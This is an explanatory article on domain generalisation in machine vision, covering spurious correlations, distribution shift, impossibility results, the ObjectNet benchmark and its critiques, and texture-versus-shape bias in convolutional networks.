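# Domain generalisation in machine vision and the limits of testing outside the training distribution

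## What it means to generalise to a new domain

Domain generalisation is the problem of building a machine-learning model that works on kinds of data its training did not include. A domain is a source or condition from which data come, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of picture. A developer has labelled images from a few domains and needs the model to work in another, from which no images are available yet. The problem arises when a hospital buys software trained on other hospitals' scans, or when a carmaker's cars will drive in cities that its cameras have never filmed.

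A standard example is a classifier, a program that takes in an image and outputs a label, trained to tell cows from camels. Nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, so a rule about landscape is enough to label almost all of them correctly. A classifier that learns this rule does well until it gets a photograph of a cow on a beach, which it labels "camel". The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere.

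*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) offered the story of a network trained on cows and camels as a thought experiment, but people have since come to think it happened. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits the training to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who did not train such a network. Their paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, presents as an anecdote three photographs of cows with the labels that Clarifai, a commercial service, produced for them. For a cow in a pasture, the service gave "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third, also by the sea, the service gave "mammal" but not "cow".

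### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally test a classifier by shuffling their labelled images and splitting them into a training set and a test set. They train the model on the first set and measure its accuracy on the second, whose images were not used in training. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its examples.

Testing a model on held-out images works because the training and test sets come from the same probability distribution over images and labels, called the training distribution. Each test image is a new random draw from it, so the share of correct answers estimates the model's true accuracy on that distribution. If the true accuracy is 95% and the test set has 10,000 images, the measured accuracy will nearly always be within about half a percentage point of that.

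A test set estimates a model's accuracy only on the distribution it was drawn from. If the training and test images both show cows on grass, a model that identifies cows by the grass will score well, and a test set ten times as large would only measure that score more precisely. Shuffling the data before splitting it can also hide a problem that the data could have revealed. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Keeping the writers apart would have better tested how a model copes with a new writer's handwriting.

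### The formal problem

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. The developer has samples from training domains $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and wants a classifier $f$ for an unseen domain $P_{\text{test}}$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each answer, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss in the new domain:

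$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate on $P_{\text{test}}$. Developers cannot compute it during training because they have no data from $P_{\text{test}}$. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), instead picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training images, ignoring which domain each image came from.

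A classifier usually has to work in more than one unseen domain, and researchers disagree about how to score it across them. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, treat domains as random draws from a larger distribution and minimise the average loss over those draws. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the loss in the worst domain of a set. The average suits a company that has a thousand sites and can tolerate failures at a few, but the worst case matters more to people who depend on a site where the classifier fails. Using the worst case also requires a limit on which domains belong to the set, since Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical environments, such as one in which someone has switched off the Sun.

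Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the learner also receives unlabelled data from the new domain, such as photographs from the new hospital without the diagnoses. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes the two problems by this access to data. In domain generalisation, the learner receives no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled, before training ends.

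### Three kinds of shift

A new domain can differ from the old ones in its images, in how common each class is, or in how images relate to labels.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of images changes but the right label for any given image stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing only on cartoons. Another example is ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions.

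In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe a collection that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs. A classifier that is right on 95% of dogs and 75% of cats would be 85% accurate on the first collection and 93% accurate on the second, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged. Label shift is the easiest of the three shifts to correct. If the developer knows the new frequencies, weighting each dog in the training set by 1.8 and each cat by 0.2 makes the training set match them.

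The relation between image and label changes when the same image should get a different label in the new domain. This can happen when two groups of people do the labelling. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, mention that one labeller's "grass" is another's "lawn". A classifier that perfectly reproduces the first labeller's choices will be marked wrong on those photographs when tested against the second labeller's.

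A photograph of a cow on a beach can be described as two kinds of distribution shift, depending on what the classifier has learned to use. If it uses the whole photograph, the shift is in the images, because the correct label is still "cow". If it uses only the background, the relation between the background and the label has reversed.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier uses two cues, background and shape, to tell cows from camels, which appear equally often. The background indicates the correct animal in 95% of training photographs but only 10% of those seen in deployment. The animal's shape, often blurred or seen from an odd angle, indicates the correct animal in 80% of photographs in both settings. Errors in the two cues are independent.

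A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies 5% of training images, and one that relies on shape misclassifies 20%. Ordinary training compares only average error, so it selects the background classifier. Letting the classifier combine the cues doesn't help. The background is right and shape wrong in 19% of training images (0.95 × 0.20), while the reverse is true in only 4% (0.05 × 0.80). The best policy is therefore to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which means shape never changes an answer.

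The first classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 10% in use, whereas the shape classifier would have scored 80% throughout. On a random held-out test, the first scores 95% and the second 80%, so a developer who trusts the test will pick the wrong one. When the two cues agree, they are right about 99% of the time in training but only 31% of the time in use.

Whether this is a bad choice depends on the aim. Suppose a share $q$ of new places has the reversed background and the rest resemble the training data. The background classifier's average accuracy is then 0.95 − 0.85$q$, which stays above 80% until $q$ reaches about 18%. If reversals are rarer than that, the background is the better cue on average. It is the worse cue for maximising worst-case accuracy, even if only one new place has the reversed background.

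Arjovsky and colleagues tested generalisation to a new domain with a coloured version of MNIST. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A network with ordinary training got 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would get 50%. A network that received the images in greyscale got 73.0% in the test, so the training images contained enough information to do much better. The colour cue varied between the two training domains and the digit cue did not, and a family of training methods tries to exploit such differences.

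One might object that shape is the weaker cue in both examples only by construction. In real photographs a cow's shape is an excellent guide, and a perfect learner would not need the grass. The usual reply, given in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), is that background colour is a very easy signal to use and relying on it barely increases the loss. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds this into a simulation of cows and camels: the background matches the animal 95% to 99% of the time, and the animal's own features are a hundred times smaller in scale. This is a plausible account of real networks, but the simulation can't confirm it because its settings assume it.

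### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even a better method could not have predicted the reversal without some information about the new domain. Suppose a mirror domain contains the same photographs that arrive in use in the worked example, but with every label swapped. Any classifier gives the same answers in both domains because the images are the same, so each answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the classifier's two accuracies must add up to 100%. The shape classifier gets 80% in the original domain and 20% in the mirror, the background classifier gets 10% and 90%, and no classifier can exceed 50% in both.

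*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" distribution on which it does badly. No classifier does better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all distributions.

Unlabelled photographs from the new domain would not settle the matter. They would show that the two cues now disagree on 74% of images, up from 23% in training, so a developer would know that something had changed. They could not show which cue had broken, because the domain and its mirror contain the same photographs. A standard bound, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, sets out, has the same gap in it:

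$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{Err}_{\text{old}}(h) + A + \lambda$$

Here $A$ measures how differently the two domains distribute their images, judged by how often pairs of the available classifiers disagree in each, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single available classifier achieves on the two domains. If background and shape are the only classifiers available, $A$ is 0.74 − 0.23 = 0.51 and $\lambda$ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The background classifier's error in use is then at most 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.96, and its actual error is 0.90. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate $A$, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, which are unavailable.

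We can reasonably assume that the relation between image and label stays fixed across domains, so that cows are not all labelled "camel" in the new one, but this assumption is fairly weak. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it does not guarantee success, even when the learner has unlabelled data from the new domain. The two domains' images must also be similar, and some available classifier must do well on both. Intuitively, a fixed rule could still assign any labels to images in a region that the training images do not cover.

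Restricting the candidate rules does not remove the difficulty. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives the correct labels for a growing finite part of an infinite set of inputs. They show that once there are more than two candidate rules, no fixed amount of training is enough for every order in which the inputs might arrive. With two possible labels and three rules, at least two of the rules agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many. If the learner sees those inputs first, it can't tell that pair apart, however many it sees. A guarantee therefore depends on which data come first as well as on the set of rules.

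The same limit applies to tests run only in the familiar domain. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers two systems that behave identically in every situation that domain covers, while a hypothesis about their behaviour in deployment is true of one and false of the other. Such a pair always exists if deployment puts enough weight on situations outside the familiar domain. A test that wrongly rejects the hypothesis 5% of the time when it is true will reject it at most 5% of the time when it is false, which is no better than rejecting it at random 5% of the time.

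Every method relies on an assumption about how new domains relate to the training domains. Muandet and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label is stable or changes smoothly as the inputs change. Blanchard and colleagues assume that training and new domains come from one common source, so the training domains can be treated as a statistical sample of that source. The sample size is then the number of domains, however many images each contains, and several standard benchmarks contain four domains.

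### Where the problem came from

The formal problem grew out of an effort to automate a blood test in which a specialist sorts the cells in a patient's sample by type. Blanchard and colleagues described it in the 2011 conference paper that preceded their longer article. Laboratories had plenty of sorted samples from past patients, but each patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution, and the classifier has to work on new patients. Their classifier does use the new patient's unlabelled cells, so under the stricter definition that came later, it is close to domain adaptation. Muandet and colleagues used the same example in 2013 but emphasised domains that are unavailable during training. Computer vision researchers raised the problem separately, as dataset bias. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify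 which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They also trained car classifiers on one of six datasets and tested them on the others. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking true cars first, fell from 53.4% on the training dataset's own test images to 27.5% on the other datasets.

### ImageNet and the networks trained on it

One of those twelve datasets was ImageNet, which became the field's main training dataset. It contains about 14 million images from search engines, but most published scores are based on a version with over a million images in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is the correct label, or top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses.

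Two kinds of network dominate machine vision. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and later layers combine the results over increasingly large areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers both pick up dataset bias easily. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated an earlier test in which a network has to name the dataset an image came from. They used three large collections of web images that they had expected to be hard to tell apart. A convolutional network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images and a small vision transformer for 82.4%, against 33.3% for guessing. When they split a single collection at random into fake datasets, the task soon became impossible,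 so memorisation does not explain the results on the real ones. The test does not show how much harm the differences between collections do, because a network could tell the collections apart by their subject matter and still recognise a cow in all three.

Liu and He also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the outputs of a network whose parameters stay frozen, to measure what information those outputs already contain. Their network had been trained without any information about which collection an image belonged to, yet the probe identified the correct collection about 78% of the time.

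Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples from the benchmark. A model such as OpenAI's CLIP trains on images paired with captions until it gives each image and its caption similar numerical codes. To classify a photograph, the user writes the class names, and the model picks the name whose code is closest to the image's.

Pretraining makes it hard to say what a new domain is. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that is trained first on a large general collection of photographs, then on sketches, and is then tested on photographs, which count as the unseen domain in the benchmark. Its score partly measures how much it retained from the first stage of training after the second.

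## ObjectNet: familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts. ImageNet's test set is the same size. In ObjectNet, a chair may be lying on its side in a bathroom, photographed from above. People recognise most of the objects, but the leading image classifiers of the 2010s, which did well on ImageNet, got most of them wrong.

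Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, trace the problem to the source of ImageNet's photographs, which is the web. People post what they want others to see, and hardly anyone posts a chair lying on its side, so ImageNet's chairs tend to be upright and in rooms where chairs belong. The held-out test images have the same patterns, so a classifier can rely on the room and the pose, as the cow classifier relied on grass. Barbu and colleagues tried to break these links by choosing each object's room, rotation and camera angle at random, much as researchers in a medical trial choose at random which patients get the drug.

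### How workers took the photographs

The photographs came from 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who took them in their own homes. Each worker got a list of ten kinds of object and picked one they had. The instructions then specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.

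A rotation is hard to describe in words, so the worker's phone showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker turned the real object to match and lined it up with the same box drawn over the camera's view. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. They almost never saw a picture of the object they had to find, because it might have led them to choose one that looked like it.

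Barbu and colleagues began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for reasons such as being too heavy to move, dangerous or confusing (workers could not agree on what an armband is), and another 52 because too few people own them. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet.

Workers submitted 95,824 photographs. Barbu and colleagues checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who did not have the object. Another 20% came from places that employ many workers, where the same backgrounds would have recurred. The checkers rejected an image only if it clearly broke the instructions, because a stricter rule would have removed objects that people find hard to recognise. The lenient rule also left some wrong labels in the dataset.

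Randomising three properties leaves many others uncontrolled. Every object is an indoor one that a person can safely move. Some classes tend to have a particular colour, and some objects are more likely than others to appear in someone's hand. Some are hard to balance in odd positions, so the rotations in the photographs are less random than those in the instructions. Barbu and colleagues list all of these limits. They also let workers choose where in the room to put the object and how much else to leave in the picture, and this became the main point of dispute.

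### Rules against learning the test

ObjectNet has no training images, and its licence forbids using its photographs to update a model's parameters. Developers usually fine-tune on a new dataset, meaning they continue training an existing network on some of its images. The network then learns the dataset's incidental patterns as well as its objects, so its score on that dataset would no longer measure domain generalisation.

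Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which the tester must remove before running the network. Developers train on ever larger collections of images from the web, which can include test images by accident. The border lets anyone search a training collection for ObjectNet's photographs. The search won't find similar photographs by other people, which a web-scale collection may well contain.

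### The 40-point drop

Barbu and colleagues tested six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The comparison used only the 113 classes that the two datasets share, so the choice of classes does not explain the drop. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their accuracy on the two datasets showed no sign of narrowing over those six years.

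Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary estimate of about 95% for human accuracy, based on seven annotators who named the objects in a scene. This task is easier than the network's. A person looking at a crowded kitchen counter can name the mug, the plate and the spoon, while the network's first guess must match the one labelled object.

### Does random placement explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to their controls. As support, they broke down the accuracy of one network, ResNet-152, by room, rotation and viewpoint. The best room for a kettle is probably not the best room for a pillow, so they ranked the settings within each class and then averaged the ranked results over classes. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the settings in which the network did well, its accuracy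 mostly returned to the ImageNet level.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking the settings after seeing the results produces a gap even where the setting makes no difference. A shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. Suppose that the network is right 29% of the time in every room, which is ResNet-152's overall top-1 accuracy. The accuracy measured in one room then has a standard error of

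$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07$$

By chance alone, the best of four such measurements exceeds the worst by about two standard errors on average, which is nearly 15 points. The true figure is probably a few points lower, because luck matters less in classes that the network almost always gets wrong. The same calculation for the three viewpoints gives about 10 points, so much of the reported gap for background and viewpoint could be luck. The results for rotation are noisier still, because each of the 50 rotations has only about three photographs per class.

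The three gaps add up to 50 points, but that total overstates how much of the drop they explain. Each gap is the difference between the worst setting and the best, and ObjectNet's overall score is already an average over good and bad settings, so moving from the average to the best would recover only about half of each gap. This doesn't mean that rotation is harmless. A fairer check would choose the best settings for each class on half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half.

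Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their rule against fine-tuning on ObjectNet. If the photographs were hard only because they looked unfamiliar, a few examples should have fixed the problem. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on the shared classes. Top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64, which was half of the dataset. With all 313 classes, the corresponding figures were 23%, 28% and 31%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points.

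The gain on the shared classes is not quite comparable with those 37 points, because a network that already scores 29% has less to gain than one learning its classes from scratch. The 31% on all 313 classes is more informative. Still, retraining only the last layer amounts to fitting a linear probe, so the low scores show that the features ResNet-152 learned from ImageNet do not separate these objects well, but not why. A new last layer would help little whether the network could not cope with rotated objects or could not pick out a spoon on a crowded counter.

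Random assignment justifies comparisons within ObjectNet, such as between chairs on their sides and upright chairs. The headline drop in accuracy, however, is between ImageNet and ObjectNet, and nobody randomly assigned photographs to those two datasets. They differ in cameras, lighting, clutter and the particular chairs that people own, and any of these differences could explain part of the drop.

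### Cropping to the labelled object

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) examined the difference in clutter between ImageNet and ObjectNet. An ImageNet picture usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet picture often shows several. A network that answers "table" when the label is "spoon" may have correctly recognised a table in the same photograph. Measuring top-5 accuracy helps only a little, because all five guesses can name other objects in the picture.

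Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks, three of which Barbu and colleagues had used, on the contents of the boxes. With his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. The gain was only 10 to 15 points when compared with the published scores for whole photographs, which were higher than his. He suspects that the original team had averaged over altered copies of each image, but their code was not available to check.

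The larger figure is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because everything else stayed the same. The smaller one measures how much of the published drop disappears, and a gap of 25 to 35 points remains. Borji calculates that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet. He agrees with Barbu and colleagues that the networks do badly on these photographs.

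The results for single classes fit the idea that clutter lowers accuracy. One network's accuracy on bananas was 27% on whole photographs and 70% on photographs cropped to the bounding box. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, cropped or not, and Borji found that their photographs usually show a single pin in someone's hand.

Borji's result weakens the original claim by less than subtracting the recovered points would suggest, because cropping does more than remove the other objects. It also enlarges the labelled object and cuts away most of the room, which was one of the three things that Barbu and colleagues had randomised. Some of the recovered points may therefore come from removing a misleading background, such as a bathroom. Cropping leaves rotation and viewpoint unchanged. Still, Borji's result rules out attributing the whole 40 to 45 point drop to unusual positions.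 A good part of it comes from the surroundings and the size of the object in the frame, and that part also includes the effect of clutter, which nobody controlled.

### How hard the photographs are for people

While drawing the boxes, Borji noticed that many photographs are hard for people too. Some objects are in dim light or half hidden behind the hand that holds them. Others look unlike the rest of their class, and he could identify one pet food container only by reading its label. Some classes are easy to confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks, or bath towels and dishrags. He also found plain errors, including a mislabelled pillow. The photographs that were easy for a network tended to look easy to him too. He describes these observations as somewhat anecdotal. He doesn't count the hard or mislabelled images, so it is unclear how far below 100% a perfect classifier would score.

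*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), whose team included several of ObjectNet's makers, later measured how difficult images are for people to recognise. The team took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering the same 50 classes. They cropped each image around its object and showed it for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed immediately by a patterned image that interrupts further visual processing. The viewer then picked one of 50 class names. The team defined an image's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the viewers picked the correct name. After removing faulty images, they had about 200,000 answers for 4,771 images.

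ObjectNet and ImageNet were about equally hard for people, and most images in both were easy. In a smaller laboratory version with 12 viewers, those given ten seconds were almost always right. Networks still did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the difference grew as the images became harder for people.

In the dispute about clutter, Borji had compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with scores for whole ImageNet images. Mayo and colleagues cropped both, and networks still did worse on ObjectNet, while people did almost equally well on the two datasets. Some of the original drop must therefore come from how the objects themselves look, which is closer to what Barbu and colleagues had claimed. Unusual rotations and viewpoints are the obvious candidates, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of differences in wear, shape and lighting.

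The finding that people do equally well on both datasets is consistent with Borji's examples. Mayo and colleagues chose 50 classes that were unlike one another, which excluded many of the confusions Borji listed, and they discarded mislabelled images. People would probably do worse on the full 313 classes.

They also compared small and large networks from the same families. In most families, the larger networks narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. The clear exception was CLIP, whose larger versions narrowed the gap on both, and the team had no explanation for this.

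### Where scores stand

Scores have risen a great deal since 2019. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of networks from Meta that learn from captions, as CLIP does. The largest was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million captioned videos. Its zero-shot accuracy is 88.2% on ObjectNet's 113 shared classes and 85.4% on ImageNet. Taken at face value, these scores show that the 40-point gap has closed and that accuracy is now slightly higher on ObjectNet.

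The two scores come from different tasks, though. On ImageNet the network has to choose among 1,000 class names, some of them very similar. Borji points out that five are kinds of turtle. The ObjectNet score covers 113 classes of household object, and a shorter list leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Barbu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 113 classes for both datasets. Repeating their comparison would require the new network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of those classes, with its choices limited to those 113 names.

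Comparing networks of different sizes is safer, because the lists of names stay the same. The smallest Perception Encoder scores 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the shared ObjectNet classes. The largest is 7 points better on ImageNet and about 16 points better on ObjectNet. It also receives images at twice the resolution, so the improvement is not due to size alone, but newer networks almost certainly classify these photographs far better than those of 2018 did.

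Bolya and colleagues object to the now-standard 113-class version because it favours networks that are good at ImageNet's classes in particular. Their largest network scores 79.0% on all 313 classes. The full set also separates networks more clearly. Their network's lead over InternVL-C, another large network that learned from captions, grows from 7.6 points on the shared classes to 11.8 on the full set.

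Another set of results comes from tests of DINOv3, a newer network that learned from images without captions. The researchers used ImageNet's labelled training images to fit linear probes to several networks, including the largest Perception Encoder. SigLIP 2, in the table below, is Google's caption-trained network.

| Network and method | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
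|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 89.3% | 80.2% | – |
| SigLIP 2, linear probe | 89.1% | 78.6% | – |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 88.4% | 79.0% | – |

The last column is empty for the probes because a classifier that learned only ImageNet's classes cannot name the other 200.

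Switching from written class names to a probe raises Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points but lowers its ObjectNet accuracy by 8.0. SigLIP 2 gains 4.1 points on ImageNet and loses 9.4 on ObjectNet. The networks are frozen, so only the step from outputs to labels has changed, and the outputs still contain whatever information allowed 88% accuracy in the zero-shot test. A plausible explanation is that fitting this step to ImageNet's labels, which isn't done when using written names, makes it rely on any feature that predicts the label in ImageNet, including an object's usual room and pose.

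The 8 points do not measure that effect alone, because a zero-shot classifier for the shared classes can choose among 113 names, while a probe trained on ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers. Unless the tester blocks the irrelevant ones, the probe can label a household object as an animal or a vehicle. The testing procedures also differ in smaller ways. Bolya and colleagues test each dataset twice, once with images cropped to the centre and once with images squashed into a square, and report the higher score. They also put the class names into sentences written for each task, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which uses ObjectNet to test how well networks resist deliberately altered images, puts every class name into the same short sentence.

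A controlled experiment would train a probe on one frozen network, using ImageNet's pictures of the 113 shared classes, and compare it with the network's zero-shot classifier for those classes on the same photographs. Until someone does this, the results suggest that training a classifier on ImageNet's labels lowers accuracy on unusual photographs, but they don't show by how much.

The probe results show that a network can do well on ObjectNet without learning from captions, although captions may help. CLIP's good results on hard images had suggested that captions were the key, but DINOv3, which learned without them, comes within about a point of Perception Encoder on ObjectNet when both use probes. Its predecessor DINOv2, which also learned without captions, scored only 66.4%, although it was just 1.1 points behind DINOv3 on ImageNet.

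Multimodal chat models, which take in images and answer in text, also do worse on unfamiliar images in at least some other visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) covers 24 of these, including jigsaws, counting points and imagining folded shapes. GPT-6 Astra answers 92.6% of the in-distribution questions and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answers 71.3% and 48.7%. These are zero-shot results, so "in-distribution" refers to the benchmark's data rather than the chat models' own training data, and some of the drop may be because the out-of-distribution questions are harder. The tasks are also very different from naming objects, so the results are a poor guide to how the same models would do on ObjectNet.

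Developers now see ObjectNet results while they are still designing their networks. Bolya and colleagues developed their training method one change at a time, and after each change they checked ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy over six test sets, including ObjectNet. One change, which combined heavier random cropping with altered brightness and mirrored images, raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. These checks respect the licence, because the team never updated a parameter on an ObjectNet photograph. But a method chosen partly for its ObjectNet score will tend to do better on ObjectNet than on new photographs that played no part in the choice. Barbu and colleagues had expected this, and automated most of the collection process so that researchers could regularly replace ObjectNet with new photographs.

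## Cue-conflict images: do networks recognise texture or shape?

ObjectNet shows that a classifier can fail on unusual photographs, but a drop in accuracy does not show which properties of an image the network relied on. Cue-conflict images test this more directly by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The network's label then indicates whether it relied on shape or texture. People nearly always answer "cat". Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave this image to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN) with 50 layers. Its top prediction was "Indian elephant", with 64% confidence, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

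Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. A few earlier findings didn't fit this assumption. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's outlines but lose its surface texture.

### Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their textures were photographs of many bottles side by side. The team replaced any source picture that at least one of their four networks misclassified, so that a network's failure on a combined image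 could not be due to a source picture it couldn't recognise on its own.

They then merged the pictures in pairs by style transfer. This method gradually alters an image until the layout of a neural network's responses to it matches the object picture and the overall statistics of those responses, regardless of position, match the texture picture. From the 7,680 possible pairs, the team made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which the two categories are the same.

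Ten people classified the images in a dark room. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The team did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and told viewers there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same images, and the team grouped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

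### The shape-bias score

The score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks therefore favoured texture, as did deeper, wider and more compact networks and one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

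The shape-bias formula leaves out images that a network labels with neither category, and there can be many of these. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture answers separately for a ResNet-50 they had trained. The network gave the shape's category for 11.7% of images and the texture's for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 19.5%. It gave some other answer for the remaining 40%. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

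The researchers also tested whether people could change their strategy. Viewers told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as before. Those told to ignore shape still gave many shape answers, which suggests that people find shape hard to disregard.

### Why not use silhouettes or outlines?

The team also ran a simpler test, removing the texture to see whether networks could still name the object. They used black silhouettes and line drawings made by an edge detector. People did much better than the networks on the silhouettes, and the gap was larger on the line drawings.

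A line drawing differs from a photograph in almost every respect, so a network trained only on photographs may fail on it because the whole image is unfamiliar, even if the network normally uses shape. Style transfer keeps colour and surface detail across the image, so the result is closer to a photograph and contains both shape and texture cues. This makes the test fairer to the networks, although an image of a cat with elephant skin is also unfamiliar.

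### How much of the bias comes from training

The preference for texture could come from the design of convolutional networks or from the images used to train them. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. In one set, each image was a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from using shape.

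The team then looked at how developers crop ImageNet's pictures for training. Standard training uses random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Altering the colours, blurring the images and adding noise also increased shape bias. Combining all three alterations with larger crops, and using stronger alterations and longer training, raised it to 62.2%. The share of images classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. ImageNet accuracy fell by about five points, to 71.1%.

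Changing the network's architecture had much less effect. A version of ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

Even networks that favour texture retain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted linear probes to a frozen ResNet-50. The probes identified the shape category of a conflict image 66.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and the texture category 80.9% of the time. Accuracy on shape fell in the final layers, so some of the texture bias arises there, as the network converts features into a label.

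### What the ratio hides

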